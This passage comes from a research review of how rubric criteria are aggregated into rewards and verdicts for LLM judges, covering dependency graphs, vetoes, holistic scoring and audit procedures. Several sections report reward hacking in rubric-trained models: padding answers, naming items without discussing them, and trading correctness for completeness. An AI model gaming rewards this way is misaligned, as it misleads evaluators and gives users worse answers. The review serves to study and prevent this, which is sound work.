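Some criteria matter only if another one holds. Citing evidence deserves credit if the facts are right, and a missing medical disclaimer deserves a penalty only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent these relations as a graph and reduce a criterion's credit or penalty when its prerequisite is in doubt. If $p_i$ is the judge's score on criterion $i$, the adjusted score is

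$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product covers every criterion $j$ that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for $i$ that remains if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $i$ doesn't apply without $j$. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.1 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for the evidence criterion. Its adjusted score for evidence is $0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2) \approx 0.25$.

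Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with this rule, a plain weighted sum, and a hard gate that used the same graph but gave no credit when a prerequisite failed:

| Benchmark | Weighted sum | Hard gate | Soft graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 cases) | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| PLawBench, legal reasoning | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |

The hard gate did worse than the weighted sum on all three benchmarks, and a Llama model showed the same pattern. Lv and colleagues suggest that the hard gate discards valid credit when the judge is unreliable. If the judge wrongly fails one prerequisite, the gate removes the credit for every criterion that depends on it. On human-labelled cases, the hard gate kept 23% of the valid credit for dependent criteria, while the soft graph kept 65%.

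Strict grouping succeeded in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but the judge there read each group as a whole and gave it one verdict. When a gate multiplies separate verdicts, the whole answer fails if the judge wrongly fails it on even one criterion. If a judge recognises each satisfied criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that satisfies ten criteria passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

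Lv and colleagues got about half of the graph's gain by writing each prerequisite into the criterion itself and keeping the plain sum. This raised the average over both models and all three benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. The graph's links also have to be correct, since randomly rewired links did slightly worse than no graph on HealthBench. The graph can't represent criteria that are alternatives to each other or supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

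### Vetoes

Other designs reserve the hard gate for a few forbidden behaviours. *CARE* (2026) calculates the usual rubric reward and multiplies it by the pass/fail scores on a separate set of criteria against reward hacking, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. The paper credits earlier work, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), with showing that such vetoes can work. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, gives partial credit for positive criteria but cancels both that credit and the credit for a correct final answer if the response makes a listed mistake.

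A veto suits behaviour that no other quality could excuse. A response that avoids the forbidden behaviour still gets a graded reward, so a veto should produce fewer identical rewards than a rule that requires a response to meet every criterion.

There is little direct evidence on how much a gate contributes in such systems. Yu and colleagues trained a model on tasks with images, using their gate on essential criteria. Across 15 benchmarks, it averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a model rewarded for the final answer alone. But the method also added detailed criteria, stretched the scores and used stricter checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

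Zhang and colleagues had better results using a non-compensatory rule to choose between finished answers than using one for training. On 500 school mathematics questions, their selection rule returned a separately derived and checked answer where possible, and otherwise the most common answer. It was right 58.2% of the time, compared with 56.8% for an unrestricted judge, a difference small enough to be chance. Using their gate on logic and factuality as a training reward brought no improvement over ordinary training. They argue that turning seven scores back into one number loses the distinctions again. The evidence is weak, though, because they trained a single small model with one random seed and mostly compared only two answers at a time.

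### A holistic score as the reward

Gunjal and colleagues got better results from implicit aggregation than from explicit aggregation when training Qwen2.5-7B, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle". Their reported gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond are for implicit aggregation over a judge with no rubric, not over explicit aggregation. Rubric quality also affected the results. In a separate test, the HealthBench score was 35.9% when an LLM wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer and 32.0% when it wrote them without one.

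The medical experiment gives a clearer comparison because the holistic judge and the weighted sum used the same checklist. The holistic score raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.7 for the 4B model and from 29.5 to 47.6 for the 8B model. The gain may not come from preventing compensation, since a holistic judge can also trade criteria off. The judge may have done better by marking answers down for faults that no criterion mentioned, such as burying the main advice.

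A holistic score also makes the outcome depend heavily on the judge. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of training Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics and five different judges. The resulting models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was about half the best model's gain from training.

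Holistic scoring didn't stop answers from growing either. In a test with a limit of about 4,000 characters, 4% of the untrained model's answers reached the limit. After training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, the share was 16%, and with GPT-OSS-120B it was 97%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, an explicit length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

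### Missing criteria as a rival explanation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already found that rubric training could make answers worse, but it gave a different explanation: rubrics list what an answer should include and leave out most of the ways it can go wrong.

They first separated this problem from mistakes by the judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the unanimous rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

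Using the better judge didn't solve the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Criteria for what an answer should contain made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and criteria for being correct or avoiding something made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational and ran each training set-up only once.

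*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a partial test of both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, asking the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking:

| Aggregation rule | Appropriateness with the original criteria | With the extra criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

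Adding the missing criterion to a weighted sum raised the score by 8.2 points, and grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9. Doing both helped more than either alone, so the two explanations are compatible. Even together they don't account for the whole loss, because the best combination still scored ten points below the untrained model. The test probably overstates the support for the missing-criteria explanation, since the new criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria for appropriateness.

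Some methods try to fix the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so a fixed template is less likely to match what the judge is checking. However, a model can still compensate for failing a hard criterion by meeting an easy one of equal weight, because if every criterion is equally likely to stay in, each adds about the same to the score on average.

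### Where adding up criteria worked

Training against the same weighted sum improved writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate models for four domains and scored each on 200 prompts. The judge checked whether answers dealt with the main request first, suited the user, left out unhelpful material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with a weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item under a weighted sum |
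|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 |

The last column shows the editing test repeated in each domain. Medicine had the largest fall, and it was also where naming an item without discussing it raised the reward most. The science criteria often required a derivation, so merely naming an item did not raise the reward, but adding correct, unrequested material still raised it by 10.8 points. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically barely helped. Only ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered most of the loss, so the wording of the criteria mattered there as well as how they were aggregated.

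The writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested material, by 18.9 points, but the answers still improved. On WritingBench, the 4B model's score rose from 49.2 to 64.6 with a weighted sum and to 67.1 with ProRubric. Judges without a rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers can't explain the difference, though they suggest that a writing model may work extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

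In science, it isn't clear that the weighted sum made answers worse overall. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained model's answers, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90% of decided pairs. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether completeness or focus mattered more.

Training against a weighted sum can work better when the user wants a complete answer. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully a model answers scholarly questions, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1 for the 4B model and by 65.8 to 64.9 for the 8B model. Models trained with ProRubric tended to summarise the main research methods and leave out a few obscure ones. For a user who wants a full list, each extra method has some value of its own, as a weighted sum assumes.

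## Stating the rule openly and checking it

A grader's owner can make the aggregation rule visible by having the AI only score each criterion and using a short program to combine the scores. Anyone with the scores and the rule can then reproduce the verdict, or change the rule and see which verdicts change.

### An auditable procedure

Pan and colleagues recommend keeping three jobs apart: scoring the criteria, working out which winner the rubric supports, and adding any further trade-off. In practice, this gives a procedure with six steps:

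1. The rubric's owner writes down the criteria, the scale for each one and any trade-offs already settled, such as a maximum weight. This specification gets a version number.
2. An LLM judge or a person scores each criterion without naming an overall winner.
3. Software saves the scores, along with who or what produced them and the order in which the responses appeared.
4. A program applies the declared rule. If the rule allows a range of weights, the program names a winner only if every permitted weighting picks the same one.
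5. If the result is undecided and the owner needs a winner, the owner adds a trade-off, saves it as a new version and runs the program again.
6. Any pair that is still undecided stays that way or goes to a person.

The third step needs enough detail for a later auditor to reproduce the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch logged the random seed that shuffled their response options, but they used undated model names for their judges. A developer can update the model behind such a name, so an auditor who reruns the judges might get different scores.

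The fourth step takes little compute because the program makes no further calls to a model. The program also has to treat missing scores differently from conflicts. If the judge never returned a score for accuracy, the program should report an error, because readers would take "undecided" to mean that the scores were complete and the rubric was at fault.

The fifth step is the easiest to abuse, because an owner who sees the conflict before choosing a trade-off can pick one that produces the winner they prefer. A new trade-off should therefore apply to every pair the rubric covers, and the program should recompute all of their verdicts.

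A record for the two pasta answers might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responses | A: curt and correct. B: friendly and complete, with an error |
| Source of the scores | Model name and dated version, one call per criterion, both orders |
| Differences (A minus B) | Accuracy +1, explanation −1, tone −1 |
| Evidence on accuracy | B gives 80°C as the boiling point at 1,500 metres |
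| Rule, version 1 | Weighted sum, with at least 10% of the weight on each criterion |
| Possible difference | −0.80 to +0.60 |
| Result | Undecided |
| Added trade-off, version 2 | Accuracy has at least 55% of the weight. Reason: cooks will act on the answer |
| Possible difference | +0.10 to +0.60 |
| Result | A wins because of the added trade-off |

Someone who disagrees with this verdict can see whether to challenge the accuracy score or the 55%.

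When a judge already follows the declared rule, applying that rule in code changes only how the verdict is documented. Pan and colleagues applied a dominance rule in code to two reasoning judges' scores for 700 pairs of real chat responses, with each pair shown in both orders. This changed seven verdicts by Qwen3-8B and none by the larger Qwen3.8-27B.

### Declaring part of a trade-off

An owner who can't choose exact weights may still be able to set limits on them. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by people in the US and UK. Participants compared the chatbots on task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, then named an overall winner. The researchers applied each rule to the participants' criterion scores and checked the result against the participants' overall verdicts, without using an LLM judge.

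Dominance alone decided 78.0% of the 30,425 comparisons. The researchers then added the premise that every criterion has between 20% and 40% of the weight. To see what this settles, suppose response A is better on three criteria and B on one. The worst case for A gives B's criterion 40% and the other three 20% each, so A still wins by

$$0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = +0.2$$

If A is better on two criteria, B is better on one, and they tie on the fourth, the worst case for A is $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.4 = 0$, so the pair stays undecided. The premise therefore settles only three-to-one conflicts. It raised the share of decided comparisons to 80.5%.

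A second version protects safety by raising its maximum weight to 55%. The other criteria keep their 40% maximum, and the minimum drops to 10%. If safety is the only criterion favouring B, A's worst case is now $0.45 - 0.55 = -0.10$, and the program defers. If the only criterion favouring B is something other than safety, A still wins by at least 0.2. A response that is worse on safety can still win when the owner adds a further premise, so safety doesn't have a veto. This version decided 79.7% of comparisons.

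The published counts make it possible to separate the comparisons by how strongly the criteria conflict. The last column covers only comparisons in which the person named an overall winner:

| Criteria | Share of all comparisons | Rule's winner differs from the person's |
|---|---|---|
| One response dominates | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Three against one, with safety not the lone exception | 1.7% | 2.8% |
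| Three against one, with safety the lone exception | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Two against one, with one tie | 7.3% | 13.1% |

The two kinds of three-to-one conflict together have a disagreement rate of 3.9%, more than four times the rate for dominance. The safety version's caution about the third row was justified, although the rates in the second and third rows are based on only 14 disagreements each.

These differences barely affect the overall figures. Adding the three-to-one conflicts raises total disagreement only from 0.87% to 0.97%, because dominance decides most of the comparisons. The combined rule stayed well below the 2.5% limit set by Pan and colleagues, but the newly decided comparisons alone would have exceeded it.

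The 20% minimum is also exactly at a boundary. With a symmetrical rule of this kind, any higher minimum would settle the two-to-one conflicts as well, and a minimum of one sixth or less would settle no conflicts. Even raising it from 20% to 21% would increase the share of decided comparisons from 80.5% to 87.8%, and the added comparisons would be those with the highest disagreement rate.

It makes sense to have people review undecided comparisons. Suppose the owner uses equal weights to get as many winners as possible, then sends the two-to-one conflicts to reviewers. These conflicts make up 8.3% of the verdicts but contain 54% of the disagreements. Reviewing the same number of verdicts with the smallest overall leads would find only 27%, because many small leads come from pairs in which one response is slightly better and no criterion favours the other. A statistical model trained to predict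 disagreements did about as well as selecting the two-to-one conflicts. When the researchers also counted cases in which the person had called a tie, the model did better, finding 32% of the errors compared with 24% for the two-to-one conflicts.

### Finding the weights from a few choices

Some owners can't give even rough limits for the weights but can say which of two responses they prefer. Each choice rules out some weights. Suppose one response is more truthful and the other is more helpful by the same amount. An owner who picks the more truthful one must give truthfulness more weight than helpfulness.

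Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 raters from MultiPref, who had scored chat responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. For each rater, they used up to four of the rater's early choices between responses with conflicting scores and kept every set of weights that fitted those choices. For two raters, no weights fitted, so the program recorded the contradiction and went back to using dominance.

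The remaining weights settled another 110 of 4,847 later comparisons. The rater had named a winner in 106 of these, and the rule picked the other response in 16, or 15.1%, compared with 0.7% for dominance. Using up to eight choices didn't lower the error rate, with 16 errors in 95. An error rate of 15% may be acceptable for comparing two chatbots over thousands of questions, but an owner should know about it before using the rule to decide individual cases.

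People may give better information if they can see what a program has inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues described people's inferred preferences in plain statements, such as that they like emotional films, and let them correct the statements. In two preregistered experiments with about 450 people each, one on moral dilemmas and one on films, the corrections improved predictions of later choices.

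### Learning the weights from labels

With more data, an analyst can learn the weights from labelled pairs. Cao and colleagues kept their 21 judges' answers on the 87 attributes and fitted new weights to three quarters of the labelled pairs in each dataset. When tested on the remaining pairs, agreement with the labels rose for every judge, and the average increased from 66.48% to 71.97%.

Much of the gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench. Its pairs consist of a plain preferred answer and a more elaborate rejected one, and the longer answer was preferred only 3.8% of the time. Weights that favour plainness get almost all of these pairs right, and agreement on them rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from 5.49 points to 3.99.

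The researchers also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which adjusts the judge itself on the same labels. The table gives agreement in percent, with either 256 labels per dataset or all the training labels (typically about 2,100 per dataset):

| Judge | Unchanged | Fine-tuned, 256 | Reweighted, 256 | Fine-tuned, all | Reweighted, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
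| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges when there were few labels, but fine-tuning did better for three of them when there were many. Cao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can learn trade-offs that vary from one question to the next, while reweighting uses a single set of weights for each dataset.

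Listing the important attributes as a rubric in the judge's prompt was less effective than combining the judge's separate answers on them with fitted weights. The researchers tested both methods on the six attributes with the largest weights. The fitted weights did better by 1.8 to 2.8 points for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. This is a fair test of stating criteria without stating how to combine them, since the judge had to decide the trade-offs when using the rubric.

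Using six attributes gave 70% to 87% of the gain from using all 87. Asking about six attributes in both orders takes 12 calls per pair, compared with 174 for all 87.

Anyone can read learned weights, but they come from labellers' judgments and nobody set them deliberately. If labellers preferred longer answers out of habit, the weights will raise the scores of longer answers. An owner who publishes such weights still has to decide whether to accept them.

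### Combining several judges

Another approach gives each criterion its own judge and learns how to combine their scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used ten judges, each scoring one criterion such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, to predict the ratings of 2,000 answers. An LLM produced those ratings by playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

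| Method | Variance explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Mean, rescaled by linear regression | 0.544 |
| Generalised additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A generalised additive model applies a separate fitted curve to each judge's score and adds up the results, so an auditor can plot how each criterion affects the total. The model did almost as well as the neural network, which is much harder to inspect. More than half of its advantage over the plain mean came from rescaling, which changes no rankings, so the choice of formula mattered less than the full advantage suggests.

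The characters' different tastes limited the results more. When Sprejer and colleagues predicted the average rating of all 14 characters instead of the rating of one character chosen at random for each answer, the additive model reached 0.695. It was also more robust than the plain mean when some judges became too harsh or too generous, because it could learn to correct for their scales. But it can't correct the ratings it learns from, and its performance fell below 0.40 when half of the simulated raters avoided extreme scores.

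Harmlessness was among the criteria that contributed least to the predictions. That may be accurate for ordinary questions, where few answers are harmful, but an aggregator trained on them could give safety almost no influence in the rare cases where it matters. A declared minimum weight or a gate would prevent this.

Combining the same kind of verdict from several models doesn't necessarily improve on using one model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall choices, while a majority vote of three LLM judges agreed with the expert majority on 69.2%. The test had only 100 samples, so the difference may be due to chance. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that agreement among LLM judges isn't evidence that they agree with people.

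### Putting a limit on bias

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* offers a mathematical guarantee about features that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as formatting. Let $D$ be a set of responses, $D'$ the same set after a random change of this kind to one item, and $M$ the procedure that produces the final scores. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau\,\big] \le \delta$$

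With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the scores taken together have at most a 1% chance of moving by more than 0.5.

To achieve this, the method makes many such changes, measures how far the scores typically move ($\Delta$), pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The guarantee requires $\tau > \Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$, so with these settings $\Delta$ must be below about 0.035. If reformatting typically moves the scores by 0.7, the method has to shrink their spread to about a twentieth of its original size. On Arena-Hard Auto, the adjusted scores correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

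The method does less than the paper's title suggests. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so a response that ranked first because of its headings still ranks first unless the noise moves it. The noise doesn't secure the guarantee either, because the formula only limits how much can be added. The guarantee would also be fully met by a procedure that gave every response the same score.

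The method is more useful as a warning not to make much of the gap between two models whose scores are almost equal after the adjustment. The guarantee covers only the responses and the kind of change tested, plus any other changes whose effects are no larger. It does not help decide how to weigh accuracy against tone.

### An exact rule doesn't repair wrong scores

The main objection is that a program can apply the right rule correctly to the wrong scores. Pan and colleagues measured how much this matters with MultiPref, in which four people judged every pair. They applied the dominance rule to one rater's criterion scores and compared the result with that rater's overall choice. Then they replaced those scores with the average of the other three raters' scores, changing nothing else.

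| Source of the criterion scores | Comparisons | Disagreements with the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | 2,707 | 16 (0.6%) |
| Average of the other three raters | 2,707 | 780 (28.8%) |

On a smaller set of 2,175 comparisons, scores from just one other rater produced disagreement in 29.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the rater's own scores, so averaging did not cause the disagreement. The same rule produced every verdict.

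The 0.6% figure probably makes a rater's own scores look better than they are, because a halo effect would pull them toward the rater's overall choice. The same applies to HUMAINE, where each person supplied both the criterion scores and the verdict. The 28.8% includes reasonable disagreement about what is helpful as well as mistakes. Still, disagreement rates below 1% are unlikely when a grader's scores come from anyone other than the intended person.

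LLM judges have the same difficulty. Pan and colleagues told GPT-6.1-sol to defer whenever criteria conflicted. On the 23 MultiPref pairs where all four raters had seen the same conflict, it still named a winner in 16 of 45 usable answers. All 16 answers followed the rule, because the model's own scores showed one response dominating the other, with no conflict between criteria.

Separating the scoring from the verdict didn't bring the grader closer to human raters. In another test, GPT-6.1-sol either gave criterion scores and a verdict together, or gave only the scores and left the verdict to a program. When both the grader and the human rater named a winner, they disagreed in 55 of 153 cases with the first method and 56 of 153 with the second. Qwen3.8-27B didn't improve either. The auditable procedure makes errors easier to find, but these results don't show that it makes the verdicts more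 accurate.

### The case for holistic verdicts

If explicit rules don't improve agreement, an owner might reasonably prefer a strong judge's overall verdict. Such a judge can weigh the same quality differently in different cases and notice faults that no criterion mentions. This may be why holistic scoring beat a weighted sum in the medical training experiment.

Reweighting also hurt judges that already reasoned well. On the difficult problems in JudgeBench, Cao and colleagues found that fitted weights lowered Kimi-K3's agreement with the labels from 93.5% to 80.5% and Gemma-4-31B's from 88.3% to 77.3%. These judges could apparently work out which answer was right, and a weighted sum of 87 impressions lost some of that information. Reweighting helped weak judges, raising DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's agreement from 50.6% to 66.9%.

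Splitting a judgment into parts can also hide what is missing. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked judges whether a reference text fully supported an answer, with omissions counting against it. On questions that need several answers, half of the responses left out half of the reference's content. The table gives accuracy for three ways of judging:

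| Judge | Check each claim in the answer | One holistic judgment | Check each claim in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

A judge that checks each claim in an answer can approve them all and still miss what the answer leaves out. The holistic judgment did better and used fewer tokens, but a list drawn from the reference did best. Zhang built the labels in a similar way to that list, which partly explains its lead. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard, checking the answer's claims did slightly better than the holistic judgment. The results are evidence against a badly chosen list more than against lists in general.

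Other evidence favours separate criteria. *Thomson* (2026) reports that a single overall score correlated with legal experts' ratings at only about 0.35, and that scores based on criteria drawn from a model answer came much closer to the experts' ratings. *Prosa* adds that an overall score is hard to reproduce and that only a strong judge can combine everything reliably.

Accountability is still the strongest reason to prefer an explicit rule, especially when a grader can reject someone's essay or loan application. It may not matter much when the stakes are low and the grader's verdicts have usually matched people's choices.

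An owner can also request a holistic verdict in a separate call and save it beside the rule's result. If the two differ, a person can check whether the rubric lacks a criterion, the judge misread a response, or the judge weighed the criteria differently from the rule. The call has to be separate because a judge that has just listed its scores under a stated rule will usually return the verdict those scores imply.

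### What an audit should report

A single agreement figure can't show where a grader went wrong. An audit needs at least three measurements:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion accuracy | Compare the grader's score on each criterion with scores from the intended people | The grader misreads responses, or the criterion is unclear |
| Rule compliance | Apply the declared rule to the saved scores and count verdicts that differ | The grader uses an undeclared trade-off |
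| Agreement with the intended people | Compare verdicts with those people's overall choices | The scores, the criteria or the trade-offs don't match what they want |

The test in which a program supplied GPT-6.1-sol's verdicts shows why all three figures are necessary. Rule compliance was 100% by design, so an owner who published only that figure would appear to have a perfect grader. But the criterion scores matched the chosen rater's 63% of the time, and the verdicts went against the rater's choice in 37% of the cases where both named a winner.

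The audit should also report the share of pairs the grader left undecided, since a grader can avoid most errors by deferring on every difficult pair. It should report errors separately for pairs that dominance decides and pairs that depend on an added trade-off, because the HUMAINE totals hid a fourfold difference between them.

Finally, the audit has to name the people whose judgments the grader is meant to match and show how often they agree with one another. In MultiPref, using another human's criterion scores still led to a disagreement rate of 30%, which makes a rate of 37% look less bad. The two figures come from different samples, so they are only roughly comparable, but much of what looks like the grader's error may be disagreement between people, which better scoring can't remove.
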